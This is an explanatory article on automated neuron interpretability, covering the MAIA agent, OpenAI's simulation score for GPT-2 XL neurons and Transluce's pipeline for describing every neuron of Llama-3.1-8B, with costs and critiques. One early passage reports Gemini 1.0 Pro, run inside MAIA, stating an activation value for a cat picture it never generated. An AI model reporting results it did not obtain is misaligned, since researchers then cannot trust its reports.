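MAIA sometimes settled on an answer too soon. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then stopped and gave a description that fitted little besides that picture. The prompt may encourage this, since it includes an instruction to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than before. The fresh copy of GPT-4V was meant to reduce this confirmation bias, but Rott Shaham and colleagues still recommend human supervision.

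MAIA's experiments also depended on the quality of its images. The editing model sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, which could lead MAIA to a wrong conclusion. Switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3 raised the average activation on best-fitting images from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP, but slightly lowered it for DINO. Some of the gain may have come from using DALL-E 3 in the test as well.

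At first, cheaper models could not replace GPT-4V in MAIA. Gemini 1.0 Pro reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer and cheaper GPT-4o, and had to repeat about 30 neurons because the first run gave no description. The open vision models it tried often failed to write code that would run. Local vision models can now run MAIA, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses them for up to 25 rounds per concept. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents both to find sparse dictionary features and to test explanations of them.

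Cost was the bigger obstacle to describing a whole model. An agent calls a large model in every round, and each call has to include the earlier results as well as any new images, whereas a one-pass explainer reads a neuron's exemplars once and writes a description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) put the price of GPT-4 explanations at $200 for 1,000 neurons with five prompts each, or about 4 cents per explanation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later estimated that Llama 3.1 could explain 1.5 million sparse dictionary features of GPT-2 for $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each.

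Covering both polarities of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B takes 917,504 descriptions. That would cost about $800 at EleutherAI's rate, but about $92,000 with an agent that cost even ten cents per description. MAIA's published tests on real neurons had covered only 300. Researchers therefore turned to one-pass explainers for complete sets of descriptions, although these do not test each guess with new inputs.

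## The simulation score: judging a description by the activations it predicts

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI generated descriptions of neurons from recorded examples and graded every one. They reasoned that a good description should let someone who has nothing else predict when the neuron fires. Given "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", for example, a reader can go through an unfamiliar text and mark where the neuron should be active. The closer those marks are to the real activations, the better the description. GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations from them.

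### Explain, simulate, compare

The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the researchers ran it on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave the five excerpts with the highest activations to GPT-4, which served as the explainer. They listed each excerpt one token per line, with each token followed by its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then completed a sentence about what the neuron responds to.

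In the second step GPT-4 was the simulator. It received the description and a text, without the activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The researchers didn't simply take the likeliest number. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so they looked up the probabilities of "0", "1" and so on up to "10", rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the expected value:

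prediction = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the simulator assigns a probability of 50% to 0, 30% to 8 and 20% to 10, the prediction is (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 10) = 4.4. When the probability is spread across several numbers, the prediction falls between them, whereas using only the most likely number would give 0 in this example.

OpenAI used an "all at once" prompt, which gets predictions for a whole excerpt in one call instead of the 64 needed to ask about each token separately. The prompt lists every token of the excerpt with the word "unknown" where its activation should be. GPT-4 writes no reply. As it processes the list, it computes probabilities for what could come next at every position, and the researchers read the probabilities of the eleven numbers at the positions where "unknown" appears. Each prediction depends only on the text up to that token, which is fair because a GPT-2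 neuron can't respond to later tokens either.

This method works only if the simulator's provider reveals those probabilities. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as its simulator because the GPT-4 interface didn't return them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which still uses the simulation score, has Gemini Flash write its predictions as a list of numbers instead.

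The last step compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations. Random texts alone are a poor test because most neurons fire rarely, and a neuron that stays at zero gives the simulator nothing to predict. OpenAI therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random texts and texts on which the neuron was highly active. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), there were five of each. At 64 tokens per text, that makes 640 pairs of predicted and real activations per neuron.

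The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the true activation at a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and each sum runs over all the tokens in all ten texts. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. The scale doesn't matter, so if a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, a simulator that predicts 0 for the first and 5 for the second still scores 1.

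### A neuron for "stop"

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The table shows the neuron's activations on ten tokens (counting "don't" and "won't" as one token each) and the predictions that follow from three descriptions.

| Token | True activation | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
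| stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| won't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| until | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The exact description scores 1. Scoring the other two starts with the true activations, which average 2. They are 8 above the average at two tokens and 2 below it at the other eight, so the sum of their squared deviations is 2 × 64 + 8 × 4 = 160.

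The description "The word 'stop'" predicts 10 three times, so its average prediction is 3, and its squared deviations add up to 3 × 49 + 7 × 9 = 210. Multiplying the actual and predicted deviations gives 8 × 7 at each of the two tokens where it correctly predicts 10, −2 × 7 at the bus-stop token, and −2 × −3 at each of the other seven tokens, which add up to 112 − 14 + 42 = 140. The score is 140 / √(160 × 210), or 0.76.

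"'Stop' after 'don't'" predicts 10 at one token and 0 at the other nine, so its average is 1 and its squared deviations add up to 81 + 9 = 90. Multiplying the actual and predicted deviations gives 8 × 9 at the correct token, 8 × −1 at the one it misses and −2 × −1 at each of the other eight, for a total of 72 − 8 + 16 = 80. The score is 80 / √(160 × 90), or 0.67.

Each description is wrong about one token, yet the broad one scores higher. This result depends on the text. If one more of the ten tokens were a plain "stop", the broad description would fall to 0.61, below the narrow one. If none were, it would make the same predictions as the exact description and also score 1. Five random excerpts will seldom contain the word "stop", and the top excerpts are chosen because the neuron fires in them, so an overly broad description can easily go undetected. This is why EleutherAI considers the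 score biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards a description for covering the neuron's activations more than it penalises false alarms.

The example is close to a real case. OpenAI credits Leo Gao, one of the researchers, with discovering a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Like MILAN, the explainer received only examples that strongly activated the neuron. Unless one of them mentioned a bus stop, GPT-4 had no basis for a description narrower than "the word 'stop'".

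### The results for GPT-2 XL

Most of the scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that the predictions account for about 2% of the variance in the activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 0.160 on a sample of 400 of the neurons. On the same sample, a rule that ignored the description and predicted activity throughout the five top texts scored 0.227.

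OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI takes such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It also says most of these neurons are not very interesting. Some of the more interesting ones depend heavily on context. Pichat and colleagues list a neuron that responds to "had" only in hypothetical situations, one that responds to "together" after "get", and one that responds when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

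To look for neurons like these, the researchers made a table of each neuron's average activation on each token and used it to predict the neuron's activations. The table doesn't account for context, so a neuron that it predicts badly may depend on the surrounding words. Using comparisons like this, the researchers found neurons that respond to similes, among others.

A low score doesn't show whether the neuron lacks a short description, the explainer failed to find one, or the simulator misapplied a good one. The choice of simulator does affect the score. When Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of the same 400 neurons to other simulators, the average score was 0.125 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model built to choose among fixed answers. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger simulators did better in OpenAI's experiments but never matched people. Transluce later trained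 a simulator specifically for this task.

OpenAI reports that descriptions written by people for comparison scored higher than GPT-4's, but Pichat and colleagues report that the human descriptions also scored low. So a better explainer could close only part of the gap to a perfect score, and the rest must come from the neurons, the simulator or the five excerpts that the explainer sees.

Scores also fell with depth. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Larger subject models scored much worse than smaller ones, and OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The lower scores for larger models were awkward for the project, whose stated aim was to interpret OpenAI's largest models and detect safety problems in them.

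### Attempts to raise the score

One remedy was to test the explainer's first description against possible counterexamples. The researchers asked GPT-4 to think of some, ran GPT-2 on them to get the neuron's activations, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the results. For the "stop" neuron, a useful counterexample would be a sentence about a bus stop. OpenAI found that these revisions raised scores. MAIA later used a longer version of this process, with images and over many rounds.

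More capable explainers also wrote higher-scoring descriptions, though the gains were slow. OpenAI also trained subject models with different activation functions, and their neurons were easier to describe.

Changing the format of the explainer's prompt had only a small effect on scores. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt followed by its most activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124, so the prompt format was not the main reason for GPT-4's low scores.

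The largest gain came from describing directions, which are weighted mixtures of the neurons in one layer, instead of single neurons. OpenAI's researchers started from a random direction and had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the process with a new description. Atkinson and Feucht report that the final directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusted them to fit their descriptions and left the neurons unchanged. Still, it shows that short phrases can predict the activations of some directions in the layer well, but not those of most of its neurons.

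### Checking the score by ablation

Correlation treats every token alike, whether or not the neuron's activation there matters to the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore also used a more demanding test, which they called ablation scoring. They ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average, which is what a person who knew nothing about the context might guess. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simpler notation is

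ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered and the normal next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens and texts. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If substituting the average activation causes a divergence of 0.020 and substituting the simulated activations causes one of 0.005, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that changes the model's predictions as much as the constant average does scores 0.

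*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this the resource-intensive gold standard against which OpenAI validated the simulation score. OpenAI's researchers found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it and used the correlation for most of their results. This agreement makes it less likely that high correlations come mainly from tokens where the neuron has no effect. But a description could still pass without mentioning what the neuron does to the output, because GPT-2's weights determine how the simulated activation affects the output.

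GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and simulated activations from them, so the explainer and simulator could in principle share associations that make a description predictive for them but useless to a person. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which is some reassurance. Correlation has also held up fairly well as the choice of metric. It was one of only five metrics out of 18 that passed both sanity tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), though the score has drawn other objections.

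### A public record of every neuron

OpenAI published its descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, good and bad, with their scores and the code. The data for each neuron include its top excerpts, samples from lower activation levels and the simulator's predictions, so other researchers can check a score token by token. A web tool, NeuronViewer, lets people look up a neuron and compare its description with the texts that activate it.

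This made the descriptions useful even though most of them were poor. Within months, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the best-scoring descriptions. Pichat and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the activation data for 12,800 neurons in the first two layers. Three years after the release, Chen could reproduce GPT-4's published scores for the sampled neurons from the stored predictions.

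Later databases, including Transluce's for Llama, also let anyone look up a unit, its exemplars and a description. Simulation was harder to keep because of its cost. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o mini could describe a million sparse dictionary features for $160, but that scoring the descriptions by simulation would cost $4,700, using a version in which the model writes out each prediction.

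OpenAI's method of writing descriptions is still in use. Neuronpedia is a public site for browsing the internal units of many models. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page lists descriptions that newer explainers have written using OpenAI's prompts, which Johnny Lin adapted for other models. For example, GPT-4o described a sparse dictionary feature of Google's Gemma-2B as "the beginning of a new text or document".

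## Transluce's pipeline for describing every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B

If simulation scoring takes little enough compute, researchers can have a model write many descriptions of the same neuron, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Choi and colleagues built Transluce's pipeline around this idea. In October 2024 they announced 917,504 descriptions, one for each polarity of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

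For each polarity of each neuron, the pipeline runs as follows:

1. Run Llama over a large collection of text and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is most extreme.
2. Give an explainer 10 to 20 of these excerpts and ask for a description. Do this 25 times, varying the excerpts.
3. Have a simulator predict the neuron's activations from each description, on excerpts that the explainer never received, and compute the simulation scores.
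4. Keep the description with the highest score.

Describing every neuron in the model means writing and scoring about 23 million descriptions, so Choi and colleagues trained an explainer and a simulator for the task.

### Exemplars from chats and web pages

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from web text before it became a chat model, so the researchers wanted exemplars from both chats and web text. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Each full excerpt has 95 tokens. The first 30 are the standard opening of a Llama chat, which includes a date, and the other 65 come from the start of a conversation or a random place in a web page. Llama therefore processed the web text as if a user had typed it. The excerpts never go more than 65 tokens into a conversation, so a neuron that responds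 to something that usually appears later in a chat may have no good exemplars.

Choi and colleagues split the collection into three equal parts. They took the explainer's excerpts from the first part, used the second to choose between candidate descriptions, and kept the third for final tests. They ranked excerpts by the neuron's highest activation at any token for the positive polarity, and by its lowest for the negative polarity.

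In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead described sparse dictionary features using examples from the whole range of activations. They found that using only the highest-activating examples often produces concise, specific descriptions that fit those examples but miss the rest of the feature's behaviour.

### Braces instead of numbers

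Instead of using OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers, Choi and colleagues left the text intact and put double braces around the most active tokens. For the invented neuron that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explainer would receive

don't {{stop}} and won't {{stop}} until the next bus stop

This format shows which tokens were active but not how active they were. The cutoff for marking a token adjusts so that every prompt contains at least three marked tokens. Choi and colleagues adapted the idea from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, where one of the formats used square brackets.

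With GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, the braces led to higher scores than the list. The fine-tuned simulator had learned from descriptions written with braces, which could have biased the result, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 100 neurons with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. The braces again led to higher scores. The format had made little difference in the earlier experiments with GPT-4, so it may matter mainly for less capable explainers.

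Each prompt also included one worked example, taken from 19 "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI's researchers had invented with known answers. Adding more examples lowered the scores, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes make the candidate descriptions more alike, which would hurt a method that depends on variety. They acknowledge that this can't fully explain the effect of extra examples, which lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one description. They tested these two changes with only the fine-tuned simulator.

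### Choosing the best of several guesses

Neuron L31/N8883, in the last layer, shows why variety helps. The exemplars that Choi and colleagues print for it are a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about datasets, a bug report with the status "NOTABUG" and an Italian sentence about black holes. They have no topic in common, but all four contain the letters "ab" (in Cyrillic in the Russian text). Five attempts at a description of its positive polarity, slightly shortened here, received very different scores:

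| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| Specific "delimited" terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The third candidate seems to describe the meaning of words like "stable", although only their spelling mattered. The fourth may describe the braces, which the researchers had added.

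A pipeline that took one of these five at random would score 0.25 on average. If it drew several and kept the best, the average would rise to 0.45 with two draws, 0.61 with three, 0.74 with four, and 0.86 with all five, with each extra draw adding less than the one before.

Choi and colleagues found the same pattern across 2,000 random neurons. The average score of the best of k descriptions followed a power law with a ceiling, which has the form

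score(k) = c − a × k⁻ᵇ

Here c is the ceiling, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of k shrinks the distance to the ceiling by the same factor. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 descriptions correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50, so researchers can estimate how much more sampling would help before doing it.

Simulation scores have known weaknesses as a way to compare one neuron or feature with another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the scores of sparse dictionary features changed a lot with a new random draw of examples, but little when the description was reworded. Best-of-k is a less demanding use of the score, because all the candidate descriptions for a neuron are scored on the same excerpts. Similarly, the explanation-free rules that Chen tested would give every candidate the same score, so they could not determine which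 one is chosen.

The 25 attempts are also independent, so the explainer gets no feedback on which of its guesses scored well. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *NeuronScope*. In their method, GPT-4o receives earlier descriptions with their scores and writes improved versions. On four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average scores by about 0.05. But each of up to five rounds produced eight new candidates and kept the best, while the baseline had no additional candidates, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra sampling.

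### A simulator small enough to run millions of times

Choi and colleagues ranked the candidate descriptions by scoring each one on 25 new excerpts, 20 with the most extreme activations and 5 chosen at random. Only a fifth of the excerpts were random, compared with half in OpenAI's scoring set, so this method is even less likely to detect an overly broad description.

OpenAI's simulation method was too slow for this pipeline because it needs a large model and a long prompt. Transluce instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solely to simulate neurons. The model takes a neuron's description followed by plain text, and at each token of the text it predicts an activation from 0 to 10 instead of the next token. One training example pairs a description about due dates and deadlines with "Submissions are due September 1st". The correct outputs are the real neuron's rescaled activations at each of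 the sentence's eight tokens.

Training of this kind needs accurate descriptions. If a description doesn't match the neuron's real activations, the simulator learns to misinterpret the words in it. But the researchers needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate, so they trained twice.

To train the first simulator, Transluce took about 2,100 neurons and paired each excerpt with a random candidate description, good or bad, which gave 105,450 training examples. Many of these must have been misleading. For L31/N8883, for instance, four of the five candidates would have been poor training data. The method can still work if good descriptions consistently link words to the right tokens while bad ones are wrong in many different ways, so that their errors mostly cancel out.

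The first simulator was good enough to rank candidate descriptions, so Choi and colleagues used it to pick the best one for each of 2,000 new neurons. They then trained the second simulator on those descriptions for 650 steps of 32 examples each, about a fifth as many as in the first stage. The second simulator chose the descriptions for the database. A quirk of the first simulator, such as a preference for descriptions that list exact words, could carry over to the second through the choice of training data.

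Descriptions that mention Llama's special tokens, such as the one that opens every text, caused a smaller problem because the simulator is also a Llama model and would process a special token's name as the token itself. The researchers added four stand-in tokens to the simulator's vocabulary and made sure that the first training set included the 109 neurons with at least one such description.

### Training explainers on the winning descriptions

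Sampling 50 descriptions and keeping one is wasteful if a model can learn to write the winner straight away. Choi and colleagues therefore used distillation, which means training one model on the selected outputs of another. They did it twice:

| Explainer | What it learned from | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | No extra training | 50 candidates for each polarity of 2,000 neurons |
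| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | The best of each 50 | 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron, with the best going into the database |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | Database descriptions of 8,000 neurons | Release as an open explainer |

The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini needs no worked example in its prompt. According to the fitted curves, the original model would need about 150 samples to match the score the fine-tuned one reaches with 50. The fine-tuned model's scores also level off at a higher value, so the original could not match its best results by sampling more. The Llama explainer does slightly better still, although it has only 8 billion parameters and was trained on GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. Those descriptions were each the best of 25, which helps explain the result.

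The researchers measured these gains on neurons they had not used for training. But the same fine-tuned simulator selected the training descriptions and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from wording that suits this simulator.

Transluce used the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini rather than the open Llama explainer to write the descriptions in its database, because it could get through the neurons faster using OpenAI's interface than running the Llama model on GPUs. Steinhardt's talk abstract, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, describes the pipeline as cheap and made up of open 8-billion-parameter models. That is true of the version other people can now run, but the published descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini, which is proprietary.

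### What the database cost

Choi and colleagues list two expenses:

| Item | Amount used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.8 billion input tokens, 595 million output tokens | $15,951 |
| Scoring them (simulator) | 2,891 GPU hours | $5,174 |
| Total | | $21,125 |

The total comes to 4.6 cents for each of the 458,752 neurons, or 2.3 cents for each published description. The human expert spent 3.6 minutes on one polarity of a neuron, so at the same price per description, an hour of the expert's work would cost about 38 cents. The total doesn't include the cost of running Llama over the text collection or of training the explainer and the simulator.

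Most of the money was spent on candidate descriptions that the pipeline discarded. The average candidate used about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens, and cost less than a tenth of a cent to write and score. Writing one description for each polarity of every neuron, without scoring it, would have cost about $640. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their own single-attempt descriptions cost $200 per million, which would be less than $200 for a set of this size.

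Writing the descriptions also cost exactly twice what the same number of tokens would have cost at the standard GPT-4o-mini prices quoted in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. This is probably because OpenAI charged more for running a fine-tuned model.

Scoring cost Choi and colleagues about $226 per million descriptions and took less than half a second of GPU time for each. This was only a quarter of the total cost, whereas EleutherAI had expected simulation to cost far more than writing the descriptions, and had estimated it at $4,700 per million. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they are based on different numbers and lengths of excerpts, but without a saving of about this size, best-of-25 would have been far too expensive for a whole model.

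### Scores across the layers

In GPT-2 XL, later layers had lower scores, but in Llama the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. The same dip appeared with the Llama explainer and with GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained for this task, so it isn't specific to one explainer. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores formed two clusters, which suggests that short descriptions fit one group of neurons in these layers well and another group badly.

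The most common scores in each layer were close to 0.5 or above it, while in most layers of GPT-2 XL they were near zero. The whole difference can't be credited to better descriptions, because the subject model, the texts and the simulator had also changed, and any of these could have raised the scores. Even when Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's list format, they got higher scores than OpenAI's average of about 0.15.

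The published scores are also slightly too high, because the pipeline used the same excerpts to choose each description and to score it. On 100 random neurons, scores on new excerpts differed from scores on the excerpts used for selection by only 0.04 on average, and the two were highly correlated.

### The comparison with a human expert

Four experts first described a handful of neurons each. The one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, who was also a co-author of the work, then described one polarity of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not its descriptions. The expert could also run the simulator and revise based on the score, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron. The researchers then took the best-scoring description from the expert and the best-scoring one from the explainer, and tested both on new excerpts.

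| Simulator | Automated | Human expert | Neurons on which the automated description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator had trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, which might have given them an advantage. The larger model in the second row had no such training, and the automated descriptions still scored higher with it. The difference was statistically significant with both simulators, though much more clearly with the fine-tuned one.

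In some ways this was a demanding baseline, because the expert knew the method, had beaten three colleagues at it and could try to maximize the score directly. But the expert stopped after three attempts on average, while the explainer had 25, and under the power law extra attempts matter most when there are only a few. The experiment compares 2.3 cents' worth of automated work with a few minutes of one person's time. It doesn't show how a person would do with 25 attempts, or how the explainer would do with three.

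A higher score also does not necessarily mean that a description is more useful to a reader. For the reinforcement-learning neuron, the automated description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, a larger gap than the average between automated and human descriptions. Yet the two descriptions differ mainly in which example words they list. Steinhardt's claim that the descriptions are "at or slightly above human quality" holds for how well a simulator can predict activations from them. Choi and colleagues did not ask people which descriptions they found clearer or more helpful.

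The explainer and the human expert tended to score well and badly on the same neurons, with either simulator. This suggests that some neurons are hard for either a person or a model to describe from their top excerpts. If the explainer had been missing patterns that a person could spot, the expert should have scored well on many of the neurons where the explainer failed.

### A test without the simulator

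Transluce uses simulation to train its explainers, choose descriptions and report results, so a different kind of test is valuable. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, ran one on 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. They gave each description to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the neuron's real peak activation, averaged across sentences, was higher for the first five than for the other five.

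Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time (±1.2 points), compared with 85.6% (±1.4 points) for descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote in a single attempt from the same activation data. The improvement is therefore probably real, and it can't come from wording that works only with Transluce's simulator. It is modest, though, since sampling, scoring and fine-tuning together removed a bit less than a third of the failures, at more than 30 times the price of writing one unscored description with the same fine-tuned model.

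The test is easy to pass, which may hide part of the benefit. A description that is much too broad can pass as long as some of the sentences generated from it activate the neuron. For example, "the word 'stop'" would easily pass the test for the "don't stop" neuron if one sentence in five included "don't stop". Only a test that included near misses, such as sentences about bus stops, would show the advantage of a more precise description.

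### What Transluce released

Besides the database, Transluce published the weights of the Llama explainer and the fine-tuned simulator at the end of October 2024, along with code for generating descriptions. The explainer, *llama_8b_explainer*, has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. A research group can use these releases to describe neurons on its own machines without paying for a commercial model. Choi and colleagues say the same method should work for other units, such as sparse dictionary features. Transluce later released another simulator of the same type for scoring explanations of features in Llama-3.1-8B.

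Other researchers can also use the descriptions without running the pipeline. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used them to sort the neurons that were active while the model answered moral questions. The paper did not check individual descriptions against those questions, and it treats the descriptions as labels for the measured activity, not as proof that a neuron takes part in moral reasoning.

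## What a high score does and does not establish

The description of Llama's reinforcement-learning neuron has a simulation score of 0.83. A reader who sees that number will probably conclude that the neuron responds to reinforcement learning. That conclusion depends on the score and on four assumptions:

- The test texts are typical of the texts on which the neuron is active.
- The simulator understands the description as a person would.
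- A description scores worse if it is too broad or too narrow.
- The pattern in the description is something the model learned in training.

Researchers have found problems with all four, some more serious than others.

### The texts in the test

Transluce computes each score mostly from excerpts where the neuron's activations are most extreme. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these excerpts don't represent the neuron's behaviour at lower levels. Some of the model behaviours they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, for which the description might be wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "reinforcement learning" could activate moderately on a kind of text that neither the explainer nor the simulator was given, and so influence an answer about something else.

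Paulo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same sparse dictionary feature. When the explainer model was given only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Another model then used each description to predict which test excerpts, also drawn from the whole range, activated the feature. It was correct 74% of the time with the first description and 93% with the second.

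Wider sampling doesn't always produce a better description, though. For a feature that was active on text about food, the explainer wrote a clear description from the strongest examples, and accuracy was 89%. From examples across the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, and accuracy was 54%. So it may be best to write some descriptions from the strongest examples, but a test still needs weaker ones to show how well a description fits them.

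The choice of dataset matters too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They looked at the 768 numbers in the final-layer vector that BERT computes for a whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons. Number 221 seemed to have a clear meaning on every dataset, but a different one each time:

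| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | The meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with a date at the start |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The same thing happened with other numbers. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 of these numbers, and both annotators found one 80% of the time, compared with 14% for random sets of ten sentences. On average, each number had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

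Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and nearby sentences tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often share a topic, even if the direction as a whole is unrelated to that topic.

New excerpts from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because they would probably show the same pattern. Transluce's mixture of chats and web pages gives some protection, but its test excerpts come from the same mixture, so other kinds of text could still show a different pattern.

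A neuron can also respond to several patterns within one dataset. If one pattern dominates the strongest activations, a description of it can score well without mentioning the others. Liu and colleagues tried to count these patterns, which they call modes. They had GPT-4o write several explanations of each neuron, split them into single conditions, and grouped the conditions by meaning. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 modes per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

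These counts are probably too high for a typical neuron. The researchers studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these may well be less selective than the others. They also grouped sentences written by GPT-4o rather than the excerpts, so two descriptions of one pattern can count as two modes. For one Llama neuron, the three modes were the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Each mode contains, or nearly contains, the one before it, so they look more like three guesses at one pattern than three unrelated patterns.

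### How the simulator reads a description

Feldhus and Kopf point out that it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good description or the simulator's pattern-matching. The problem is worse for Transluce's simulator, which was trained on descriptions paired with real activations. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator can learn associations that make no sense to people, and that descriptions people find harder to interpret may then score higher.

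Suppose the explainer tends to write "specific terms" when a neuron is active at the start of a line. The simulator could learn to predict activity at the start of lines whenever a description includes "specific terms". The description would score well, but a human reader could not make that prediction from it.

Transluce's comparison with the human expert is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. If the fine-tuned simulator had relied heavily on a private code in the automated descriptions, switching to the untuned simulator should have lowered their scores much more than it lowered the scores of the expert's descriptions. The average score fell by 0.23 for the automated descriptions and by 0.21 for the expert's.

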